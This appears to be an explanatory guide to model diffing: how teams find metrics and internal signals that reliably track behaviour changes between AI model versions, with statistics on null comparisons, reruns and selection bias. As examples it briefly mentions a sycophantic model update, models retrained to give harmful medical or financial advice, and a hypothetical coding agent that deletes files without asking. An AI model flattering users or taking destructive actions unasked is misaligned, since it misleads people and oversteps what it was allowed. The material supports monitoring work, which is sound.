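# Finding the Metrics and Internal Signals That Respond Most to Changes in an AI Model's Behaviour

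## What a sensitive indicator is and why searching for one can mislead

An indicator is a measurement that a team watches because it believes the measurement tracks a particular change in how an AI language model behaves. Developers retrain their models often, and each retraining produces a new version with its own weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). A version saved partway through training is called a checkpoint. For any two versions, a team can compute thousands of metrics, which are numbers calculated from a model's outputs or internals on a fixed set of prompts, such as the score on a mathematics test, the share of requests the model refuses, the average length of its answers, or the activity of one small component inside it. Most of these metrics will differ a little between the two versions, and the team has to find the few that differ because behaviour has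 changed.

Developers already run benchmarks, which are fixed tests with fixed scoring, on each new version of a model, but a benchmark covers only what its makers thought to ask about. For example, *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports two undocumented changes between versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On ordinary user prompts, the share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

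Extra tables do no harm, but a benchmark can miss more serious changes in the same way. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning prone to flatter its users and agree with them. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) suggests that an automatic comparison with the previous version might have flagged the problem before release. This is conjecture, since the researchers had not yet tried their method on any frontier model. An open-ended search like this avoids the limits of a benchmark, but the researchers concede that one comparison can turn up thousands of candidates for the team to sort, of which perhaps a small fraction matter.

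### Measuring a model from inside and outside

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called its activations. An internal signal is a metric computed from activations instead of text. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical case that illustrates most of the tools. The team retrained several small models on harmful medical advice, which made them play down symptoms and discourage people from seeking help. In the smallest model, with half a billion weights, the activations of the original and retrained versions stayed similar in the early layers and diverged most at the third layer from the end.

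Single numbers in a list of activations are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite the whole list using a few active items, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers usually label a feature after reading the prompts that activate it most. In the SAE that Ciaperoni and colleagues trained, about 1.6% of the features were active at a time. One of the features that the harmful retraining weakened was labelled "Acute injuries, burns and toxic exposures".

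A probe is a simpler tool, a basic classifier trained to detect a concept or behaviour from a model's activations. The probe in the medical study was trained to tell the old version's answers from the new version's, and was right more than 90% of the time on test data. Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. In Anthropic's post, turning up a "copyright refusal" feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B made the model refuse to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on the grounds that it was copyrighted.

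Other tools need only the text. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or labels another model's outputs. Ciaperoni and colleagues had GPT-5.3 grade the safety of medical advice from 1 to 5, and the original version averaged 3.57 while the harmful one averaged 1.97. Judges make mistakes, and Kempf and colleagues advise checking important findings by hand. Their comparison of the two Gemini versions is an example of model diffing, which means comparing two model versions to find what changed without deciding beforehand what to look for. Model diffing can use text, activations or both.

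Any observed difference might be due to chance. The usual way to judge this is to assume that nothing relevant has changed, which is called the null hypothesis, and calculate the probability of a difference at least that large under that assumption. This probability is the p-value. A p-value of 0.01 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in a hundred tries. It does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true.

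Effect size is the size of the difference, usually divided by the metric's spread. If answers average 420 words in the new version and 400 in the old, and individual answers typically differ from the average by 100 words, the effect size is 0.2. With enough prompts, even a gap this small will have a tiny p-value, so a team needs both numbers. Ciaperoni and colleagues set a threshold of 10 percentage points for a change worth explaining. On 93 prompts describing medical emergencies, the original model recommended urgent care 29.0% of the time, and the harmful retraining lowered that rate by between 8.6 and 29.0 points (a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data). The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the low end of the interval is just below their threshold.

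### Sensitive, specific, causally involved

A metric's sensitivity is how much it changes when the model's behaviour changes, relative to how much it changes when behaviour stays the same. Measuring it therefore also requires a null comparison, between versions or samples known not to differ in the behaviour being studied. Two batches of answers from the same version are sometimes enough. Comparing two models trained by the same recipe with different random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run) is a stricter test, because it also includes variation between training runs.

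A sensitive metric may still be a poor indicator. A metric is specific if it responds to the change in question but not to other changes, and it is causally involved if altering it alters the behaviour.

Suppose a team retrains its assistant on a new batch of chat transcripts, and users start to complain that the assistant praises everything they write. The team compares thousands of features across the two versions and finds one whose activity has tripled. The feature is sensitive, because it hardly changed between two batches of answers from the old version. But it is active on bullet points and bold headings, which were common in the new transcripts. It is not specific to flattery, because the same transcripts without the flattery would also have tripled its activity. It isn't causally involved in the flattery either, because when the team suppresses it, the model gives the same compliments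 in plain paragraphs. If the team used this feature to monitor for flattery, it would get a false alarm at the next harmless change of layout and would miss a later version that flattered users in prose.

Kempf and colleagues found something similar when they compared a Qwen model with a copy retrained on risky financial advice. The copy's answers averaged 68.1 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 495.8 for the original. The more important finding, that the copy gave unethical or dangerous advice, applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts, though the judge always traced it to the right model when it applied. The change in answer length is much easier to see, but retraining on any set of short answers, including harmless ones, would presumably shorten the answers as much.

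Kempf and colleagues tried two diffing methods on another model, which had been trained to assume silently that the user was a woman. Both methods missed this assumption. They found that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, which were real side effects of the training, but they found nothing about gender. Few of the prompts gave the model an opportunity to show the assumption.

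A placebo is one way to test for specificity. Ciaperoni and colleagues retrained a second copy of their medical model with identical settings on *correct* medical advice, and its rate of urgent-care recommendations did not change significantly. The interval for the change ran from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3. Medical retraining itself could therefore still have a sizeable effect, though most of the interval lies in the opposite direction from the harm.

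An internal signal can be causally involved in a behaviour to different degrees. The Anthropic project found an "American exceptionalism" feature in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Amplifying it made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The feature can evidently produce the behaviour, but it is unclear whether the model ordinarily relies on it.

An indicator can be useful without causing the behaviour it tracks. A thermometer tracks a fever, but cooling the thermometer does not treat the patient. If an indicator is only correlated with the behaviour, the next round of training may break that correlation, and this cannot be detected from the metric alone.

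### Exploring and confirming

The statistician John W. Tukey insisted that finding candidates and testing them are separate jobs. Friendly (2022), in *Rememberances of Things EDA*, traces the movement for exploratory data analysis to a paper Tukey published in 1962. Tukey (1980), in *Styles of data analysis, and their implications for statistical computing*, compares exploratory analysis to detective work. Good exploratory tools turn up many clues, some of them misleading. Critical analysis then attaches standard errors and confidence statements to those clues. Tukey uses "confirmatory analysis" to mean critical analysis of "an unexplored body of data".

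Tukey called the distinction between confirmatory and merely critical analysis crucial, but it is easy to miss. Suppose a team notices that a feature has jumped, computes a p-value from the same prompts, and reports the feature as confirmed. In Tukey's terms, the team has done only critical analysis. In his 1993 lectures, *Exploratory Data Analysis: Past, Present, and Future*, he put the requirement more strictly, saying that truly confirmatory work calls for data collected after the question has been clearly formulated. He also thought it often foolish to run a confirmatory study without an exploratory one alongside it to suggest the next experiment. When comparing models, a team can apply his rule by using an exploratory set of data to find candidates and keeping a separate confirmation set untouched until the candidates are fixed.

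*“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, disputes this division, arguing that graphs and p-values are both ways of checking a model against data. The objection is fair for techniques, since a plot can refute a hypothesis and a p-value can serve as a rough filter in a search. But it does not address whether the same observations can be used both to suggest a claim and to support it.

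The metrics that differ most between two versions of a model may not differ as much on fresh prompts, because every measured difference is part true difference and part luck. Some prompts happen to suit one version, and the random choice of words in each answer adds more noise. A metric comes top of a list of thousands because of a large true difference, a lucky draw, or most often some of each. The same luck is unlikely to recur on fresh prompts, so its measured difference tends to shrink. This overstatement is called selection bias, and it can occur even when no metric has really changed. Among 10,000 unchanged metrics, about 500 would still show a p-value below 0.05.

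### The precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have faced this problem with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood flow. It yields readings from about 100,000 small cubes of tissue called voxels, and researchers have to choose which to analyse closely. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) described making this choice and then analysing the chosen voxels with the same data as "double dipping". They read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail about their methods to judge. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim might not depend on the distorted result and many of the distortions might be small.

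Their demonstration shows how large the distortion can get. People in a scanner looked at pictures and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scanning runs to select voxels whose activity differed between conditions. They then divided the data, training a classifier on the odd runs and testing it on the even ones. It identified both the type of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They repeated the procedure on random numbers and got equivalent results. When they selected the voxels using separate data, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. On the real scans, the two results had looked equally convincing, but accuracy for the task now dropped to chance as well, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant.

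The split into odd and even runs gave no protection because it came after the voxels were chosen. The same error occurs when someone picks promising features using all the prompts and then trains and tests a probe on separate halves. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also point out that a linear classifier can always separate 100 data points in 100 dimensions, even if the points all come from one distribution. Activations often have far more dimensions than that, so a probe's accuracy on its training data is not evidence that it has found a real signal.

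Strict statistics during the search do not solve the problem either. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for the number of tests, and then compared A with B in the same data. A test that should have given a false alarm about 5 times in 100 gave one 20 times in 100. The correction established that an active region existed, but the estimate of how active it was remained biased, because voxels at the region's edge had been included when their readings under A were high by chance.

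A commentator in Discover magazine hoped that this paper, appearing so soon after a similar critique by Ed Vul and colleagues, would make the field address the error. Warnings about double dipping have since become standard, partly because researchers can do it without noticing. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes a study in which neurons show no overall response to a treatment. The researchers then sort the neurons by their activity before the treatment, and activity in the low group appears to rise. Some neurons were in that group only because their first reading happened to be low, and their activity would have risen without the treatment. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (2022) adds that double dipping often stretches over months, as researchers go back and forth between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they forget which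 came first, and a team with a dashboard of model metrics works in much the same way.

Model developers have one advantage over brain researchers because new prompts are cheap. New model versions are expensive, however, and a team often has only one old version and one new one. Testing on new prompts will reveal whether a metric ranked highest because of a lucky choice of prompts, but not whether it did so because of a quirk of a single training run.

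These hazards determine the order of the work. A team first sets up the comparison and measures how much its metrics vary when the behaviour hasn't changed. It then searches the model's internals and outputs for candidates, ranks and plots them, and corrects the results for the number of candidates tested. Before using the remaining candidates to judge later versions, the team confirms them on fresh data and tests whether they help cause the behaviour.

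## Setting up the comparison and measuring ordinary variation

Before ranking metrics, a team has to choose which two versions to compare and which prompts and settings to use. It also needs null comparisons to measure how much each metric varies when the behaviour stays the same.

### Which versions to compare

Comparing two versions of a model can only show the combined effect of everything that differs between them. For most teams the natural comparison is between the previous release and the new one, because that is the change users will experience. This comparison rarely identifies a cause, since a new release may combine new data, several new training stages and a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers update models under unchanged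 names, so teams outside the company should record the exact version and date of every measurement.

An early and a late checkpoint from the same run are better for finding when a change began. If flattery first appears around step 3,000 and a metric jumped at step 500, the metric probably tracks something else. Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend using intermediate checkpoints this way. The drawback is that many metrics drift over a training run, so two of them can rise together without being related.

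To attribute a change to one stage of training, a team needs copies of the model from just before and just after that stage. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and then train it further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to favour the better answer in each pair. Reinforcement learning, often using the GRPO algorithm, has the model produce its own answers and rewards it for good ones.

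*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong without the "before" model. The researchers mapped which SAE features are active together in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO. The top 1% of features received 42.7% of the total connection weight in the base model and 42.9% in the trained model, so training barely changed the concentration. When the researchers randomly shuffled the weights of the base model's map, the top 1% received only about 33%. The concentration is therefore far beyond chance, and anyone looking at the trained model alone might have credited it to reinforcement learning.

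Even a clean before-and-after comparison measures the effect of a whole training stage, including any mistakes in its data. Chen and colleagues wanted to use DPO to teach the model to prefer correct function calls (machine-readable instructions to other software) to incorrect ones. But all 900 rejected answers in their first dataset were rambling reasoning with no function call. Training on these pairs would have taught the model a format, and the comparison would have measured the effect of that format. The researchers noticed the problem before training and rebuilt the dataset with 398 usable pairs.

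### Which prompts to use

Some prompts must give the model a chance to show the behaviour. Two diffing methods failed to detect the hidden assumption about the user's gender, described in the previous section, largely because few prompts gave the model a chance to show it. A team worried about flattery might write prompts in which users share a mediocre poem and ask what the model thinks of it.

The team also needs control prompts, which should rarely elicit the behaviour. These should resemble the eliciting prompts in length, topic and layout, because all three affect activations. A suitable control might include the same poem but ask how many lines it has. Suppose a metric rises by 0.30 on the eliciting prompts and by 0.25 on the controls. Only 0.05 of the rise is then specific to situations that invite flattery, but a team without controls would have reported the full 0.30. Before looking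 at any results, the team should set aside some prompts from each group as a confirmation set.

Prompts close to the behaviour can be too noisy to use alone. Chen and colleagues trained their models on function calling and measured them on both general text and function-calling prompts. The effect of SFT was clear on general text. On the function-calling prompts, the trained models differed so much from one another that the method could only have detected a change at least about three times as large as the one SFT produced on general text. The researchers drew no conclusion from those prompts in either direction.

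### Keeping everything else the same

Both versions should receive exactly the same prompts. Some prompts are harder than others for almost any model, and if each version gets its own set, this variation ends up in the comparison. With identical prompts, the team can subtract the two scores on each prompt and average the differences. In Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the variance of that average for versions A and B on *n* prompts is

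$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

The covariance is positive when the two versions tend to score low on the same prompts, as two versions of one model usually do. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5 and equal variances, pairing removes half of the variance. Miller's worked example reports a reduction of a third, so a team should compute the gain from its own data.

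 The third appears to be an arithmetical slip, since the example's own figures (1/6 without pairing, less 1/12) come to 1/12.

Sampling settings should match too, most importantly temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Miller advises against setting it to zero to stop answers from varying, unless the team wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. Temperature zero turns every chance above one half into 1 and every chance below it into 0, which triples the variance between questions. Averaging several answers to each prompt works better. In the same example, averaging two answers instead of using one cuts the total variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, because the remaining variance comes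 from the choice of questions.

The scaffolding, meaning the software and text around the model, also has to stay fixed. This includes the system prompt, the template that marks whose turn it is, any tools, the limit on answer length, and the reasoning settings. Chen and colleagues found an unusually large internal difference between a base Gemma model and its chat version, but caution that the chat template may account for part of it. Kaplan found that letting a model reason before answering can hide a change that is visible with reasoning switched off.

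### Sampling the same version twice

The easiest null comparison uses only the old version. The team runs it twice with the same prompts and settings, computes every metric on both batches of answers, and subtracts. Any difference comes from the random choice of words or, where an LLM judge does the scoring, from the judge's inconsistency. Repeating this several times shows how large these differences usually are. Kaplan uses this kind of test, and also cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which answers from the same version disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Without this check, a team could mistake a similar disagreement rate between two releases for a change in the model.

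For internal signals, the team should also draw a second set of prompts of the same kind, to see how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. If the team reads activations twice on the same prompts without generating text, the two readings may be identical, and the metric will seem to have no noise.

The features that a comparison finds can depend a great deal on the prompts. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, 300 sentences in which one person hands another an object, and the model had to finish each with the recipient's name. It succeeded on 79.7% of them. They then compared 24,576 SAE features between failures and successes, and 146 still differed significantly after a Holm correction, a strict adjustment for the number of tests. The strongest feature had an effect size of 2.93 and the label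 "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only on the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of those prompts, compared with 7.5% of the rest.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis with five random seeds, including the original one. Failure rates for keys stayed high, between 75.0% and 93.3%, but the "cryptographic keys" feature ranked first only in the original run. Three other features ranked first across the other four runs. Their effect sizes in the original sample were between 2.78 and 2.90, so a slightly different set of prompts was enough to change the order.

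Chen and colleagues argue that researchers neglect variation between training runs, and they cite this result as an example, with the feature ranked top in "1 of 5 seeded runs". But in the original experiment the seeds only generated new prompts, and nobody retrained GPT-2 or the SAE. The example therefore shows variation caused by the choice of prompts. Retraining would presumably have made the ranking even less stable. The finding would have held up better if the team had reported a group of features that respond to the word "keys" instead of a single top feature.

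### Retraining with another seed

Training the same model twice with different random seeds can produce different behaviour, and sampling one version repeatedly doesn't measure this variation. The seed sets things like the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. To measure its effect, a team can train several models from the same starting point with the same recipe, changing only the seed, and compare their behaviour. A change due to the recipe should be larger than the differences between these models. Without the reruns, the team may attribute a quirk to the new training data when it would disappear if they trained the model again with another seed.

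The study by Chen and colleagues is the most thorough example. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on function calling using SFT, DPO and GRPO. Their main SFT runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights (here 0.37% of the model's total) and leaves the original weights unchanged. They audited one SFT run and trained four more that differed from it only in their seeds. Each of these five runs lasted 29 steps on 900 examples. They also completed four DPO runs at each of three lengths and five usable GRPO runs, and trained a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, with SFT four times.

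The researchers then passed 500 passages of general text through each model. Using SAEs trained on the base model, they recorded which layer 14 features were active together with which layer 22 features, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models is the fraction of all links found in either model that appear in only one of them, so 0 means identical sets and 1 means no overlap. For each recipe, they compared the distances between reruns with the distance of each trained model from the base.

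| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Models further from base than any two reruns are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama, SFT | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen, DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
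| Qwen, GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

The effect of SFT exceeded ordinary variation, but changing only the seed still moved the model more than half as far as SFT had moved it from the base. The effect of DPO was at the edge of the variation between its own runs, and five times as much training hardly changed the distance. The effect of GRPO could not be distinguished from the variation between its reruns, although the model had learned the task, with accuracy on 100 test items rising from 53% to about 89%. Chen and colleagues treat the GRPO result as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none. A change shared by all the runs might not make any of them unusually distant from the base, and the GRPO runs also differed in length and, in one case, in reward, which widened the range.

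A very large effect does not make up for a small number of runs. The average SFT distance was many standard deviations beyond the distances between reruns, but four runs yield six distances that all depend on the same four models. Chen and colleagues argue that if training changed the model no more than a rerun does, the base would be like one more run. With *k* runs, each of the *k* + 1 models would then be equally likely to be the odd one out, so the chance that it is the base is at most 1/(*k* + 1). Four runs therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.2, and it takes 19 to reach 0.05. The researchers later trained 20 SFT models, and all 20 fell outside the range, which gives a p-value of at most 1/21. They acknowledge that treating the base as another run is somewhat artificial, because every run starts from it.

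Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT models were further from the base than any of the four DPO models. Only two of the 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four separate them this cleanly, so the probability of this happening by chance is 1/35. This shows that the recipes as a whole differ, but the SFT runs had a learning rate ten times as high, so the difference may not come from using imitation instead of preference training.

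Reruns have to vary everything that ordinarily varies. The DPO runs in the table all received their examples in the same order, which probably made them look more alike than they should. When Chen and colleagues trained four more for 29 steps with shuffled examples, none fell outside the range. For the same reason, they had to set the seeds of their LoRA runs before creating the added weights; otherwise those weights would have had the same starting values in every run.

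### Rebuilding the instrument on an unchanged model

Metrics also change when the measuring instrument changes. Training an SAE twice on the same activations can produce two different dictionaries. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on identical data share only about 30% of their features. A low reconstruction error, the usual sign of a good SAE, is weak evidence that another run would find the same features. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that SAEs on a small arithmetic model stopped improving on this measure by about epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At that stage, their features matched across seeds no better than those of random dictionaries, but the match kept improving for more than 1,000 further epochs.

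A common way to follow features through training is to update the SAE at every checkpoint, starting each time from the previous one. If a feature's direction shifts, the cause may be a change in the model or the retraining of the SAE. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous data release for a paper under double-blind review, proposes a "null step" to separate the two. The researchers retrained the base model's SAE with the same recipe, but on activations from the same base model with its weights frozen, so any drift had to come from the retraining. They repeated this about a dozen times per layer, and also built chains of seven null steps to imitate a series of checkpoints.

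For one type of SAE at layer 18, the release notes list a "raw share" of 95.1%, or 91.3% after an adjustment for inactive features, but don't define the term. The paper's title, *Retraining Is the Confound*, suggests it means the share of the apparent drift that comes from retraining the SAE alone. If so, the model's own training accounts for very little of the drift. But the result has not yet passed review, and only the SAE training was repeated with different seeds. All the real checkpoints come from a single fine-tuning sequence.

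A feature can change because the data changed or because the model did. In 2024 Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described a way to tell which, by fine-tuning an SAE separately on the new data and on the new model. A simpler solution is to train the SAE once and keep it frozen. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies a frozen SAE to the same 115 neutral prompts at every checkpoint, and Chen and colleagues likewise used only SAEs trained on the base model. A frozen SAE can go out of date as the model changes, so they checked that theirs still reconstructed the trained models' activations, and it captured about 94% of the variance before and after training.

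Hardware can matter as much as the SAE. In an earlier draft, Chen and colleagues found that the number of DPO models outside the range rose from none to two to all four as training lengthened from 12 to 29 to 60 steps, which looked like a convincing effect of longer training. They later found they had processed the base model on one type of graphics chip and most of the trained models on others. Processing the unchanged base model on a newer chip moved it by 0.037, about as far as a rerun. With everything on one type of chip, the counts became the 3, 1 and 3 in the table, and they withdrew their earlier interpretation. Teams can catch this kind of error by remeasuring one unchanged model whenever they replace their hardware, software or LLM judge.

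### Prompts that share a template

All these comparisons depend on knowing how precise an average is. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample average and the true average. The usual formula for it assumes that the prompts are independent observations, but teams often break this assumption by writing a few templates and filling each with different names or details.

Suppose a team writes 20 templates and makes five prompts from each. The new version flatters the user on every prompt from six of the templates and on none from the other 14, so the rate is 30%. Because the five prompts from a template always give the same result, the team effectively has 20 observations. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or 10.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 50%. Treating the 100 prompts as independent would wrongly give a standard error of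 √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 points, and an interval from about 21% to 39%.

Real prompts from one template usually agree only partly. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which covers the cases in between:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i<j} d_{ci}\,d_{cj}}$$

Here *SE* is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of prompts, and *d* with subscripts *c* and *i* is the score on prompt *i* of cluster *c* minus the overall average. The sum counts each pair of prompts within a cluster once. The standard error grows if both scores in a pair tend to fall on the same side of the average, because the products are then positive, but the products roughly cancel if the scores are unrelated. To compare two versions, the team applies the same method to the differences between their scores on each prompt.

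The correction for clustering varies widely between tests. For Anthropic models, Miller found that it multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, by 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, and by only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The GPT-2 experiment suggests a larger factor, because its 300 prompts used only eight objects and 42 of the 61 failures involved the keys. Those counts give an ordinary standard error of 2.3 points for the failure rate, but at least 11.7 when clustered by object. The second figure is rough because there are so few clusters, but it is a better guide to how much the failure rate might change with a new list of objects.

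Two alternatives give similar results. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, repeatedly resamples whole clusters of prompts and measures how much the average varies; Kaplan does the same, treating the six paraphrases of each question as a cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) fits a statistical model in which each cluster has its own random offset. This model assumes the same degree of similarity within every cluster, so Miller's formula is safer when some templates are much more repetitive than others. Several answers to one prompt also form a cluster, so a team that samples ten answers to each of 50 prompts still has only 50 independent prompts.

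### With only one training run

Many teams cannot afford to train a large model twice, so they have no estimate of how much another training run would have differed. They can still sample each version repeatedly, draw new prompts and rebuild the instrument, because these steps need only the models they already have.

Estimating ordinary variation from a training method that takes less compute is risky. When Chen and colleagues repeated SFT with the same data and number of steps but trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the distances between reruns rose from 0.034–0.038 to 0.095–0.126. Using the LoRA figures for full training would have underestimated its ordinary variation by a factor of about three.

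Chen and colleagues faced this problem with Tulu 3, a public series of models built on Llama-3.1-8B, which provides one model after SFT, one after DPO and two after different versions of reinforcement learning. SFT moved the model 0.33 from the base, and DPO moved it another 0.20. The two reinforcement learning models were 0.10 apart, and each was at most 0.10 from the DPO model they started from. This fits the pattern in the smaller experiments, but the p-value from a single pair of runs cannot be lower than one third, and these two runs also used different algorithms. They therefore present the comparison only as a consistency check.

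A team in this position may be able to rerun only the final stage of training, which is often short, from the same starting model. A single rerun is weak statistical evidence, but it can rule out metrics that differ as much between the original run and the rerun as between the old version and the new. If even that is too expensive, neighbouring checkpoints from late in the run show roughly how much a metric fluctuates, though they probably understate the variation between runs because they share almost all of their training. The team can then report that the two models differ, but it should leave open whether the training recipe caused the difference until it trains the next version.

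## Ranking and plotting candidate metrics

Once a team knows how much its metrics ordinarily vary, it can rank them. Ranking by raw differences doesn't work, because a change in answer length, measured in tokens, will always look larger than a change in refusal rate, measured as a fraction. The usual solution is to divide each difference by a measure of spread, but the choice of measure can reverse the ranking.

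### Formulas for sensitivity

The standardised mean difference, *d*, is the effect size introduced earlier, with the spread of individual answers as the divisor:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{old}}^2 + s_{\text{new}}^2}{2}}$$

This formula needs only one batch of answers from each version, and it suits metrics whose values are spread fairly evenly around their average, such as an LLM judge's scores. It is less reliable for an SAE feature that is inactive on most answers and very active on a few, because those few answers determine both the average and the spread.

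The area under the ROC curve (AUC) depends only on the order of the values. It is the probability that a random answer from the new version scores higher than a random answer from the old one, with ties counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(X_{\text{new}} > X_{\text{old}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{old}})$$

An AUC of 0.5 means neither version tends to score higher, and 1 means every new answer scores higher than every old one. Outliers have little effect on it, so it works well for skewed metrics. But it cannot rank two metrics that both separate the versions perfectly, and it gives little weight to rare events. If a feature goes from being active on 5% of answers to 10%, and is equally strong whenever it is active, the AUC is only 0.525, even though a safety team may care a lot about that change.

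The signal-to-noise ratio divides by the spread of the null comparisons:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{|\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}|}{s_{\text{null}}}$$

Here *s*<sub>null</sub> is the standard deviation of the same difference when the behaviour has not changed, for example between reruns of one recipe. Of the three measures, this ratio is the closest to sensitivity as defined at the start, and the best choice for a team that has the reruns. Without them, *d* and AUC can still be used to order the candidates, but both may rank a metric highly even if it shifts every time anyone retrains the model.

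### Three metrics ranked twice

Suppose a team suspects that an update has made its coding agent more reckless. The team runs 400 prompts through each version and computes three metrics: the share of prompts on which the agent takes a bad action, such as deleting files without asking; a judge's recklessness score from 0 to 10; and the output of a probe, from 0 to 1.

To compare them, the team divides each difference by its standard error, which gives a *z* value. A *z* above about 2 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The probe's standard deviation is 0.20, so the standard error of its difference is 0.20 × √(2/400), or 0.014, and its *z* is 0.06/0.014, or 4.2.

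This counts only sampling error. The team also has reruns of the kind described in the previous section, so it knows how much each difference varies from one training run to another. Adding the two sources of variation gives

$$z = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{SE^2 + s_{\text{run}}^2}}$$

| Metric | Old → new | *d* | *z*, sampling error only | Run-to-run SD of the difference | *z*, both sources |
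|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-action rate | 2% → 4% | 0.12 | 1.7 | 0.005 | 1.5 |
| Judge score (SD 1.5) | 2.0 → 2.3 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Probe score (SD 0.20) | 0.10 → 0.16 | 0.30 | 4.2 | 0.06 | 1.0 |

The probe ranks first when the team accounts only for sampling error, but last when they also include run-to-run variation. Its score rose by 0.06, and retraining with another seed typically shifts it by that much. With run-to-run variation included, the judge score is the only metric with a *z* above 2.

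The run-to-run figures are uncertain. If the probe's 0.06 came from four reruns with roughly bell-shaped variation, the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.034. That would raise the probe's *z* to 1.6, still well below the judge's.

The effect size also indicates how many prompts a team needs. For an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05, the rule of thumb is

$$n = \frac{16}{d^2} \text{ prompts per version}$$

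The 16 comes from rounding 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. The judge score needs 400 prompts, the probe about 180 and the bad-action rate about 1,160. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of prompts needed. The rule assumes independent prompts, so a team whose prompts share templates needs more. Testing both versions on the same prompts and comparing them in pairs usually reduces the number.

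The rule covers only sampling error, so extra prompts don't reduce variation between training runs. With unlimited prompts, *z* would approach the difference divided by the run-to-run standard deviation. This ratio is 4 for the bad-action rate, 6 for the judge and 1 for the probe. The probe would therefore stay weak however many prompts were used, but the bad-action rate looks weak mainly because 400 prompts are too few to measure a rare event.

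### "Signal and Noise" in benchmarks

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested in *Signal and Noise* whether a ratio of this kind identifies useful benchmarks. Developers at their institution, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2), try out training data on small models before paying to train a large one. This only works if the benchmark ranks the small models in the same order as large models trained on the same data.

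They measured signal as the largest difference between any two models in a group trained with similar amounts of computing, divided by the group's average score. Their measure of noise was the standard deviation of a single model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average:

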